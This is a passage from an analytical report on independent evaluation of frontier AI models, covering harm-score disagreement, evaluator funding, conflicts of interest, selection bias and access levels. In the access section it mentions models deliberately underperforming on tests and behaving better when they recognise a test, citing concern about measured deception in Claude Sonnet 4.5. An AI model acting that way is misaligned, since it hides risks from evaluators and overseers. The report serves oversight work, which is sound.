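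Results are hard to compare across these studies because each defines safety differently. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), for example, three experts with psychiatric training rated replies across 1,000 conversations. For them, safety meant following mental health guidelines and avoiding harmful suggestions. A reply could do both and still lose marks on the Spring Health form for not asking about suicide.

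### What happened with software flaws

Computer security has had a standard severity score for years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A rater answers eight questions about a software flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. CVSS comes with detailed guidance and worked examples, so it is probably better than most AI harm scales.

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) tested how consistently people use CVSS. They surveyed 196 people who scored flaws with CVSS at work and had done so for an average of six and a half years. Each person rated four common types of flaw under version 3.1.

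One question asks whether a flaw affects anything beyond the component that contains it. A participant wrote that asking ten people would get you "10 coin tosses". For all five flaws on which the researchers checked this question, people split about 60% to 40%, barely better than chance.

Raters also judge whether an attack needs a user to do something. Suppose an attacker hides malicious code on a web page, and the code runs whenever somebody visits. Under the official guidance, the visit counts as doing something, but only 58% of raters agreed.

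Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again. Among them, 68% changed the severity grade of at least one flaw. For individual flaws, roughly 35% to 55% changed their grade.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read it. One participant described picking an arbitrary answer to force a low score, because the formula's result otherwise seemed too high. Although a formula makes a score look objective, a rater who has already decided on a score can usually find inputs that produce it.

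Most participants knew that CVSS was inconsistent and still found it useful, partly because it gave them a common language. An inconsistent score can help a security team decide what to look at first. It would be much riskier to release an AI model because it scored 6.9 and the limit was 7.

### Asking experts for probabilities

Structured expert elicitation is a more careful way to estimate quantities that nobody can measure directly. The organisers define exactly what they want to know and ask people with different kinds of expertise. Each person gives an estimate, usually with reasons. The participants then see or discuss each other's answers and estimate again. The organisers publish the results with some measure of how widely the estimates vary.

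In its 2025 study of AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, by accident or on purpose. It then asked how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities.

The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In that second scenario, it fell to 0.4% if companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

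Questions of this form could suit outside evaluators well because the work could be divided. The biology group could report whether a model had reached the stated ability, and a separate panel could estimate how that ability would change the risk.

But what experts say they would believe if something happened may be a poor guide to what they believe afterwards. The institute's earlier panel put the risk at about 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had already done so when the institute surveyed its later panel for the Active Site trial, yet that panel's median was 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the panels contained different people and the later question also counted outbreaks costing $1 trillion.

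Forecasters also disagreed much more widely than the medians show. On the later panel, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, those two figures work out to 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year.

Forecasters who knew more about the laboratory still disagreed. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the middle half of forecasts ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. The panel also expected that if novices succeeded in the laboratory five times as often, the risk of an outbreak would only about double, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

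The forecasts moved closer together after the participants saw the trial's results and each other's answers, and the median fell slightly to 0.2%. Some of this change probably came from learning, but some may have come from participants moving towards the group, which would narrow the range without making the forecasts more accurate.

SaferAI's cyber risk models, by Murray and colleagues, also relied on expert elicitation, and the nine experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers.

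### Mistakes and differences in values

Training can correct raters' mistakes but not differences in their values, so it matters why they disagree. The CVSS follow-up offers one way to tell the two causes apart. When the same person grades the same flaw differently nine months later, with no new information, most of the change is probably error, because few people's values change that quickly.

Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists in their study disagreed mostly because they had different views of good care. The clearest evidence is in the ratings for "boundaries", meaning how well a reply makes clear what an AI cannot do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, and nearly always gave a 2 when another psychiatrist gave a 4.

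Interviews explained the pattern. The strict psychiatrist gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one thought a reply only had to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Both positions are reasonable, and more practice with the scale would not have shown either psychiatrist to be wrong.

This account may not fit every disagreement in the study. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so we can't tell how often the psychiatrists would have disagreed with themselves. The paper also describes its harm scales inconsistently, with 5 as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another. This makes it hard to know whether the strict psychiatrist thought the replies were unusually dangerous or unusually safe.

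Rubrics can, in a sense, fix even some disagreements about values. The two psychiatrists would surely agree on whether a reply contained the words "I am an AI", and a rubric could include only that question and set how many marks the answer is worth. The Spring Health form similarly classifies a chatbot's failure to disclose that it is an AI as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause direct harm, so clinicians who apply the form don't have to decide for themselves how serious that failure is.

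The disagreement then moves from the people using the rubric to the people who wrote it. This is often an improvement, because critics can read a published rubric and object to it. But strong agreement between raters shows only that they applied the rule in the same way, which they could do even if the rule were bad.

Jafari and colleagues worry that longer training would make experts conform to the group. That is a good reason to avoid longer training when a developer wants independent professional opinions, but raters checking whether replies meet a published standard should conform to that standard.

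### What more raters can do

If disagreement were random, a developer could fix it by hiring more raters. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average score, where r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For severity of harm, the reliability of a single psychiatrist's rating (r) was 0.186. Averaging the ratings of three psychiatrists raises it to about 0.41. It would take seven psychiatrists to pass 0.60, which Jafari and colleagues count as good, and 14 to pass 0.75, which they count as excellent. Few developers pay 14 psychiatrists to read every reply, but a developer could afford to do so for a small, important sample.

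The formula estimates how stable the average would be, but not whether it would be meaningful. On boundaries, the lenient psychiatrist's ratings averaged 3.8 and the strict one's averaged 2.1, so the midpoint of about 3 reflects neither psychiatrist's standard. A panel of 14 would give a more stable average, but it would depend on how many strict psychiatrists the developer had invited.

An alternative to averaging the experts' scores is to publish each score with the reasons for it. If three members of the biology group rate a model's potential damage at 4, 6 and 9, an average of 6.3 hides the most useful information, which is that one of them gave a 9. That member may have thought of a route to harm that the others missed, or may just be more cautious. The developer needs to see the individual scores to find out which.

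Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their general approach before they start, then reporting the ratings separately for each approach. They also suggest that when experts disagree about a reply, it should get more human review or make the system behave more cautiously. This seems better than averaging the panel's ratings, particularly for replies about suicide, where a mistake could lead to a death.

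### Who is missing

All three psychiatrists in the study trained in the United States. In the CVSS survey, 170 of the 196 participants identified as male and seven as female, and only six said they were from Asia. Scores from such groups may reflect assumptions that nobody in the group noticed.

OpenAI has recruited more widely, and its network includes nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. But all of them are clinicians, and the company wrote the definitions of good and bad replies before asking outside experts to review them.

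Patients, carers and community health workers may judge the same replies differently. A psychiatrist might want a chatbot to direct every distressed user to a professional, but a user who cannot afford one might feel that the chatbot is ending the only conversation available to them. Spring Health consulted people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or other mental health problems when it developed its form. This is probably the best stage to involve them, because the form determines what the raters look for.

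Many countries also have little control over AI testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In one exercise, led by Singapore and Britain, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and labelled test data in Kiswahili. The published record doesn't show Kenya running any of the models.

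Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing to a test and controlling it. Someone who controls a test decides what counts as harm, how to score it, and what to do with the results, and has the computing power and model access to run it again. African researchers often supplied languages, data and tasks while institutions elsewhere controlled the rest. Projects that designed their own tests but depended on others for computing power and model access achieved partial independence at most. The study relied on public documents, so it may have missed work that nobody wrote down.

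Without local expertise, raters can mistake a serious danger for a minor one. A model's ability to write convincing scam messages in Kiswahili might barely affect its harm score if the score is based on losses in America, but a Kenyan evaluator would know which payment systems the scams target and who tends to fall for them.

Hospitals, employers and other organisations that use AI have a similar problem. They know the setting where harm would happen but, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, they rarely get the information they need from developers to evaluate it properly. A developer could fairly easily invite some of these people to join its panels. Letting them choose the questions, run the tests and publish the answers would change much more, but the developer would have to give up some control.

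## Financial independence and the choice of evaluator

A developer can gain influence over an outside evaluator by paying it, choosing it for the work, or deciding whether to offer it more work later. The developer can also hire the evaluator's staff, some of whom may already have friends at the company. An evaluator is more independent when the developer has fewer of these kinds of influence.

Who pays an evaluator can affect its independence less than its other ties to the developer. Suppose the university biology group tests a model for free, but its doctoral students hope to work for the developer and its professor wants early access to the next model. The group still has reasons to be lenient. A group that the developer pays may have fewer such reasons if a regulator chose it and it expects no more work from the company.

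Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. But a developer could still pick an independent evaluator because it expects that evaluator to give a low harm score.

### How selection lowers the score

Choosing among evaluators can bias the published result even if every evaluator is honest and nobody has a reason to please the developer.

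Suppose a model's true harm score is 60 out of 100. Three honest evaluators score it, and their scores scatter around 60 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The developer publishes only the lowest score. On average, the lowest of three such scores is 0.846 standard deviations below the true value, so:

expected published score = 60 − 0.846 × 10 ≈ 51.5

The bias grows with the number of evaluators the developer tries. The last column of the table is for the case where the developer has promised not to release a model that scores 55 or more.

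| Evaluators the developer tries | Expected lowest score | Chance that at least one score is below 55 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60.0 | 31% |
| 2 | 54.4 | 52% |
| 3 | 51.5 | 67% |
| 5 | 48.4 | 84% |

With three evaluators, a model that should fail gets a passing score two times out of three. Readers of the one published report couldn't tell, because the report itself has nothing wrong with it.

The size of the bias depends on how much honest evaluators disagree. If the standard deviation were 2, the lowest of three scores would average 58.3, which is close to the true score. Selection is therefore a small problem for test findings that anyone can reproduce and a large one for harm scores, on which experts disagree widely.

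A developer could remove this bias by publishing all three scores, but it could still favour lenient evaluators the following year. Suppose half of the variance in the scores comes from lasting habits, such as how strictly an evaluator treats doubtful cases, and half from luck. The evaluator who gave the lowest score would then give an equally dangerous model about 55.8 on average the next time, because half of the 8.5-point gap would persist. A developer that hired only this evaluator would still get a flattering score, even if it published everything.

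### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, India. The state's most polluting factories had to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor, whom they chose and paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports how researchers and the state regulator tested a different system in 473 factories over two years.

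About half of the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction among the worst polluters.

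The trial tested all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements or the bonus for accuracy. This matters for AI because nobody can measure how many people a model would have killed, whereas a second inspector can check a chimney's emissions by repeating the measurement.

The Gujarat system would transfer fairly well to test findings. If the biology group reports that a model gave sound advice on 40 of 50 tasks, a second group could mark a sample of the answers without knowing the first group's marks. For harm scores, a funder could copy the random assignment and the fixed fee but couldn't reward accuracy, because there would be no true value to compare the scores with. The 80% figure probably doesn't transfer at all, since AI evaluators work under different pressures and many care more about their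 scientific reputations than about a fee.

### Bond ratings and drug trials

A credit rating is closer to a harm score than a pollution reading is, because it is a grade for a loss that may not happen. Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the four years between Moody's starting to charge issuers and S&P doing the same as a natural experiment. It compares both agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once S&P also charged issuers, the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or had lower credit quality,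 where an agency would have the most to gain from being generous.

The comparison with Moody's rules out changes across the whole bond market as an explanation, but this was not a randomised trial. The higher ratings may also have been accurate, because an issuer might share more private information with an agency it pays, and some of that information could justify a better rating. AI developers similarly tend to give the evaluators they invite much more information than anyone else gets.

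AI evaluators may be under more pressure to please their customers than rating agencies were in the 1970s. A rating agency had many customers and could risk annoying one of them. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so an evaluator that loses one may lose a large share of its work. Inaccurate bond ratings also come to light eventually, when companies default. But if an evaluator underestimates a one-in-a-thousand annual risk of catastrophe, probably nobody will ever find out.

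Medicine has the largest body of evidence on how research findings vary with who pays for the research. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined the results of 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies with different sponsors. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two thirds of the manufacturers' studies would.

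Standard measures of trial quality did not explain the difference. A sponsor can get a good result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a low dose of a rival drug, or by measuring the outcomes most likely to improve. AI developers have similar options, such as choosing a baseline that makes marginal uplift look small. But manufacturers may also sponsor trials of drugs that already look promising, so some of the difference could be genuine.

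The evidence is weakest on the reporting of harms, which is the outcome closest to a harm score. Lundh and colleagues examined whether manufacturers' studies reported fewer harms from the product and estimated a ratio of 1.37, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93. That interval is consistent with sponsorship having a large effect on the reporting of harms or no effect at all.

### Bias that the evaluator doesn't notice

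In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that most biased auditors believe what they write, rather than knowingly hiding the truth for money. People who want to reach a conclusion examine the evidence against it more critically than the evidence for it, usually without realising. An auditor who accepts a generous assumption this year will also find it awkward to reject the same assumption next year. Moore and colleagues call this gradual process "moral seduction".

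*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which professional auditors read several invented cases and judged whether the accounts followed the rules. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve the accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor, even though none of the auditors had a real client or any money at stake.

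An AI evaluator could go wrong in the same way. The biology group had 34 clearly sound answers and six doubtful ones. If its members like the developer's staff and want to be invited back, they might honestly see the missing details in those six answers as serious gaps, which would make the model look less useful to a poisoner. The threat of punishment would do little to prevent this, because nobody in the group would think they were doing anything wrong.

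OpenAI and many evaluators follow a rule that pay cannot depend on the result, but this also does little to reduce this kind of bias. Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 for each test and hopes to do six more for the same developer. None of its fees depends on what it finds, but it could lose $3 million in future fees if the developer stops hiring it. According to Jefferson Public Radio, evaluators told the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

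METR, which takes no fees from developers, has been unusually frank about this pressure. It says in a footnote to its 2026 audit of four companies that it depends on good working relationships with them, and that this affected the design of the audit and how hard it resisted cuts to the report. METR stands by its main conclusions, but it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to them. Any careful researcher would drop a claim they couldn't defend, but METR might not have been as strict with a flattering one.

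### Donations, fees and free computing

METR relies on donations. Its listed supporters include charitable foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It doesn't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies. This policy used to be less strict. In an undated fundraising post, elizabethbarnes described METR as open to such donations as long as they did not come from senior decision-makers or make up half of its funding.

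METR's funding has grown quickly. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC (2026), and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. This should make it easier for METR to turn down a developer that sets unreasonable terms. However, it still needs free access to developers' models and has to compete with their salaries when it hires.

Unpaid evaluators can publish findings a developer might not like. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported in November 2026 that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company's AI development was speeding up. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down. METR's criticism is some evidence of independence, but not a very hard test of it,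 because an Anthropic co-founder agreed with many of METR's conclusions and investors may have been pleased by the faster pace.

Donations can also create conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the links between AI companies, charities associated with effective altruism, and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of one member organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

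Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own policy, which is whether an outsider who knew all the details of a conflict of interest would trust the assessment materially less. He thinks many people would, and asks how we would feel if oil company investors had funded the groups that inspect oil companies.

His map shows that the ties exist, but not that they have changed any results. A donor with shares in a developer also has less influence over an evaluator than the developer itself, which can end the evaluator's access at any time. Donors might even push evaluators toward finding harm, since many of them give money because they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, and an evaluator who kept finding that models were harmless could have trouble raising funds. This is a reason to be wary of a high harm score from a donor-funded group, just as readers would be wary of a low score from a group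 the developer pays.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks developers to pay a fair market price, because evaluators cannot build a lasting industry on free work. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome and grants from organisations it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Investors are another source of money. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how models perform in particular industries, raised $40 million in August 2026. Its investors will presumably want it to find customers.

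A developer can also influence who carries out the assessment after it has chosen the organisation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI has good security reasons to check who enters its building. But if it could reject people without giving a reason, it could keep out the toughest critics, leaving a team biased in the same way as the published score in the example.

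### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic chose Accenture to provide embedded evaluators and pays the firm directly for them. The evaluators come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. The two companies also have a wider business relationship, and Anthropic expects each of them to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that, in the post announcing the payments, Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better in the long term. Its reason for going ahead was that the work was urgent and no settled funding system existed.

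Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's evaluation fees, which is an advantage over a small non-profit. But it also makes money by helping other companies use Anthropic's models. In December 2025 the two companies announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches broad AI collaboration with Accenture* (2025) described as a unit of about 30,000 professionals trained to use Claude. If Faculty found Claude too dangerous to release, the finding would hurt another part of its parent company's business.

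Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and missed or ignored the fraud that destroyed Enron. The United States then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which stops auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule to stop AI verifiers from selling advice or repairs to the developers they check.

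Such a rule might not cover Accenture, because the business group sells its services to Anthropic's customers rather than to Anthropic. It might cover Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will help debug OpenAI's models during training, and that its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This is useful work, but Goodfire would then be poorly placed to judge whether the debugging had succeeded.

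### Universities

Salaries don't cover the whole cost of research, so even university researchers may need outside funding. They otherwise look more independent than most evaluators, because the university pays their salaries and a professor with tenure is hard to fire. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Of the professors whose funding it could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. Including professors who had worked for the companies made the share higher still. The paper compares this funding with that of the tobacco industry, which paid for academic research partly to find sympathetic scientists and to influence the questions scientists asked.

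The comparison with tobacco is a fair warning but shouldn't be treated as conclusive. A technology company's grant to study computer vision is weak evidence of how its recipient would rate a biological risk from a different company's model.

Some company grants pay for work very close to harm ratings. Anthropic set up a $5 million programme for outside researchers to measure how AI affects users' wellbeing. The programme offers them money, access to Anthropic's models and technical help, and Anthropic promises that they will work fully independently and publish openly. This protects each project's independence, but the company still decides which projects to fund. If it funds ten groups and renews the grants of the five it likes best, the field will slowly fill with researchers whose methods suit the company, even if the company never interferes with anyone's results.

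Computing credits are easy to overlook because no money changes hands. Anthropic's programme on the economic effects of AI offers researchers credits alongside grants. MATS is a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, and its *Financial Transparency* values the free access it received from OpenAI at $120,000 in March 2026. Researchers might not report a gift like this on a conflict-of-interest form that covers only "funding".

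Whole universities can also have deals with developers. The Australian National University announced a partnership with Anthropic in April 2026 to support research and teaching. ANU (2026) quotes a medical researcher who expects tools built with Anthropic's coding software to transform the diagnosis of genetic disease. Nothing suggests that the partnership has affected anyone's judgement of Claude. But if a biology group at such a university rated Claude, it would be judging a product that its colleagues rely on, and its head of department might not want a dispute with the supplier.

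Students may have the most to lose from giving a model a high harm score. A professor who does so still has a job, but the doctoral student who did most of the testing will be looking for one in a year or two, and the developer is among the best-paying employers in the field. The biology group could reduce this pressure by not telling the developer who gave which score and keeping anyone applying for a job there off the project. It can't remove the pressure altogether without excluding most of the people who know how to test AI models.

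### Ways to take the choice away from the developer

Most reformers think developers should pay for evaluation because they profit from the risks they create. The table compares the main proposals for charging developers or otherwise limiting conflicts of interest.

| Remedy | What it takes out of the developer's control | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled fees | Payment of a particular evaluator | Choice of evaluator, unless the fund also chooses |
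| Assignment by a third party | Choice of evaluator | Social ties, and dependence on free access for other research |
| Rotation | Long relationships with one evaluator | Choice of the next evaluator |
| Recusal | Influence over individuals with shares or job offers | The organisation's need for more work |
| Public funding | Payment | Pressure from politicians, and dependence on the developer for access |

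Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company that spent $19 billion would pay $9.5 million, and one that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. Two companies paying $50 million each would contribute more in a year than METR's donors committed in six months, so money is not the main obstacle.

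They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund and an independent non-profit could run it. The fund would pay people to examine the companies that own the forum, so much would depend on the non-profit's independence. A voluntary fund also depends on its members' continued goodwill. Kalkar and colleagues cite Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about what people can post. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, so it can't punish the board for a ruling it dislikes. But the money was meant to last six years, and the board needs Meta to keep adding to it.

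Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory instead. American public companies already pay fees to fund the body that oversees their auditors, and drug companies help pay for the government's review of their products. Under the proposal, one body would decide which verifiers are qualified, while a separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees, assign work to the verifiers and pay them. A developer could object to a verifier that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right expertise, but could not request a different one to get a better result.

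The fund would pay when verifiers reached agreed milestones, such as delivering their evidence. It would not pay more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A verifier that earned a bonus for each failure would have a reason to report trivial ones as serious, which would bias harm scores upwards.

Assigning evaluators to developers probably does more good than pooling the developers' payments. If developers paid into a common fund but still chose their evaluators, an evaluator would have the same reason as before to be lenient. Assignment can also work without a pool. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays. In the earlier example, randomly assigning one evaluator would bring the expected score back to 60, but the standard deviation would still be 10. If the fund assigned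 three evaluators and published the average, the standard deviation would fall to about 5.8.

Rotation involves more of a trade-off. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to move on after a set period with one company, as auditors of listed companies in Britain must. A new evaluator isn't used to the developer's assumptions and will be less embarrassed to question them. But it also needs time to learn how the developer's systems work, and evaluators sometimes get less than a week with a model. Rotating every few years therefore seems more sensible than rotating for every model.

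Recusal is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to start now. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family directly own shares. The rule is clear and deals with the most obvious conflicts, but it doesn't help when the evaluator's whole organisation needs the developer's business.

With public funding, the evaluator takes no money from the developer, and a company would find it harder to punish a government institute than a small non-profit. But a government that wants its country to lead in AI, or has just announced a large investment by a developer, is not neutral either. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, deals with conflicts of interest by taking money from both the US government and car manufacturers. Its funders do not review the research, and separate committees oversee the projects and check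 the results. A similar body for AI would suit academic researchers, since they are used to applying for grants from funders who don't control the findings.

### The shortage of evaluators

The strongest practical objection to these arrangements is that very few people are qualified to evaluate models. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading developers. A fund that had to choose a biological evaluator might find three suitable groups. If one had a member with shares in the developer and another had just finished its turn, only one group would be left.

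Strict rules could therefore make evaluations worse by excluding the people who understand the models best. A former employee of the developer may know which internal test is unreliable and whom to ask about it. It might be better to let this person take part in testing and disclose the connection, since others can check the findings. Harm scores depend much more on judgement, so the case for excluding the person from scoring is stronger.

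Steadier funding could fix some of the causes of the shortage. Few universities will hire staff to evaluate models if the work depends on a developer's invitation and two weeks' notice. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their fund for training, shared methods and grants to new evaluators. A fund could also pair an experienced testing organisation with specialists who have never worked in AI, such as a hospital's infection control team. The testers would supply the technical skill, and the specialists' careers would not depend on work in AI.

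New people would also help with a problem that money can't solve, the close ties between evaluators and developers' employees. Kalkar and colleagues cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva (2026), who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between them. People in the two groups often know each other and think about AI risk in similar ways. Three evaluators from this circle could be unpaid, randomly assigned and honest, yet all leave out the same danger because none of their friends worries about it. Averaging their scores would not reveal the mistake, because the scores would agree.

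## Access to the model and the right to publish

Evaluators can also miss a danger because the developer never showed them evidence of it. Suppose the university biology group tries its 50 laboratory tasks on the public version of a model and gets sound advice on only five. The model may be unable to help with the other 45, or it may be refusing to. If a version that never refuses gives sound advice on 40 tasks, the public version is safe mainly because of its safeguards, and the group can't rate that version without knowing how well the safeguards work.

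The developer decides what evaluators can see and what they can publish, so both their conclusions about harm and what everyone else learns depend on its decisions.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes access to a model, information about it, and time to work on it, and combines these into three levels.

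At access level 1 (AL1), evaluators have "black-box" access, so they can send the model requests and read its answers but can't look inside it. They still get more access than a customer, because they can use a version that wasn't trained to refuse requests, switch the filters off, and read the model's written reasoning. The developer also tells them which dangerous topics the training data included and how well the filters perform.

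AL2 adds "grey-box" access, which gives a partial view of the model's workings. Evaluators can train the model further on their own data and see how likely it is to produce each possible next word. The developer also describes its own tests in detail.

AL3 adds "white-box" access, a full view of the model's internal calculations. The developer also hands over its complete test reports and the exact settings of its filters.

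These levels describe what an evaluator saw, whereas the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how sure an auditor is of a conclusion.

AL1 and AL2 include at least 20 business days of testing, and AL3 includes more. Many evaluations are too short to meet even AL1. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra.

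The European code of practice requires "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum the code requires and that leading developers could already offer AL2, but they acknowledge that others may read the code differently.

The AEF-1 standard instead requires "sufficient technical access" for whatever the evaluator is assessing, so the right amount depends on the claim. An evaluator who wants to report how often a chatbot gives medical advice may need only the public version. The standard also recommends that developers share relevant system prompts (their standing instructions to a model), internal test results and known weaknesses. If customers will be able to train the model further, evaluators should be able to do so too. AEF-1 doesn't specify exactly when each kind of access is necessary, so it works best alongside a scale like the one above.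 An evaluator can use the scale to describe its access and the standard to argue whether that was enough.

### What each level can support

Deeper access is particularly useful for finding rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request once in 10,000 tries. A group that asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the answer. It would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If customers send the request a million times, the model will give the dangerous answer about 100 times.

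With AL2 access, the group can estimate how likely an answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. But it still has to think of the answer first, and the same advice can be worded in many ways.

The table shows what the biology group might be able to defend at each level. The results are invented.

| Access | A claim the group could defend | What it still couldn't tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
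| Public version only | "The model gave sound advice on five of 50 tasks" | Whether it was unable to help with the rest or refused |
| AL1 | "Without safeguards, it gave sound advice on 40" | Whether further training would bring out more ability |
| AL2 | "After further training, it gave sound advice on 46" | Whether the model was deliberately underperforming |
| AL3 | "We found no internal sign that it was holding back" | How many people would attack, and how much damage they would do |

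The AL3 claim matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise. Apollo worried that this might explain the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. White-box methods can help detect deliberate underperformance, though finding no sign of it doesn't prove there is none.

The last cell of the table applies at every level, so a harm score based on AL3 access could still be very wrong. A month with people who study real attacks might improve the group's risk estimate more than another month with the model.

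Developers can make up for some limits on access by giving more access of another kind. For example, evaluators with little time can get more precise results from fewer tests if they can see the model's output probabilities. But Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access can't fully replace another. A thousand pages of documents are of little use to an evaluator who has four days, and a hidden flaw in a model can be very hard to find from the outside, even with a complete description of its training data.

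More time for testing has a disadvantage too. A developer may keep changing its model during a 20-day test, so the version it releases may differ from the one the evaluators saw.

### When there is not enough evidence

Suppose the biology group thinks, before testing, that there is a 20% chance that a model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. With four days and AL1 access to the model, its tests would miss this ability 40% of the time. With two months and AL3 access, they would miss it 10% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the tests never give a false alarm. If they find nothing, then:

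chance of danger after the short test = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%

chance of danger after the long test = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

The group found nothing in either test. But if the developer has promised not to release the model unless the chance that it's dangerous is below 5%, only the long test supports a release. The short test cut that chance by more than half, so it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. After the short test, the group should report that it doesn't have enough evidence to clear the model.

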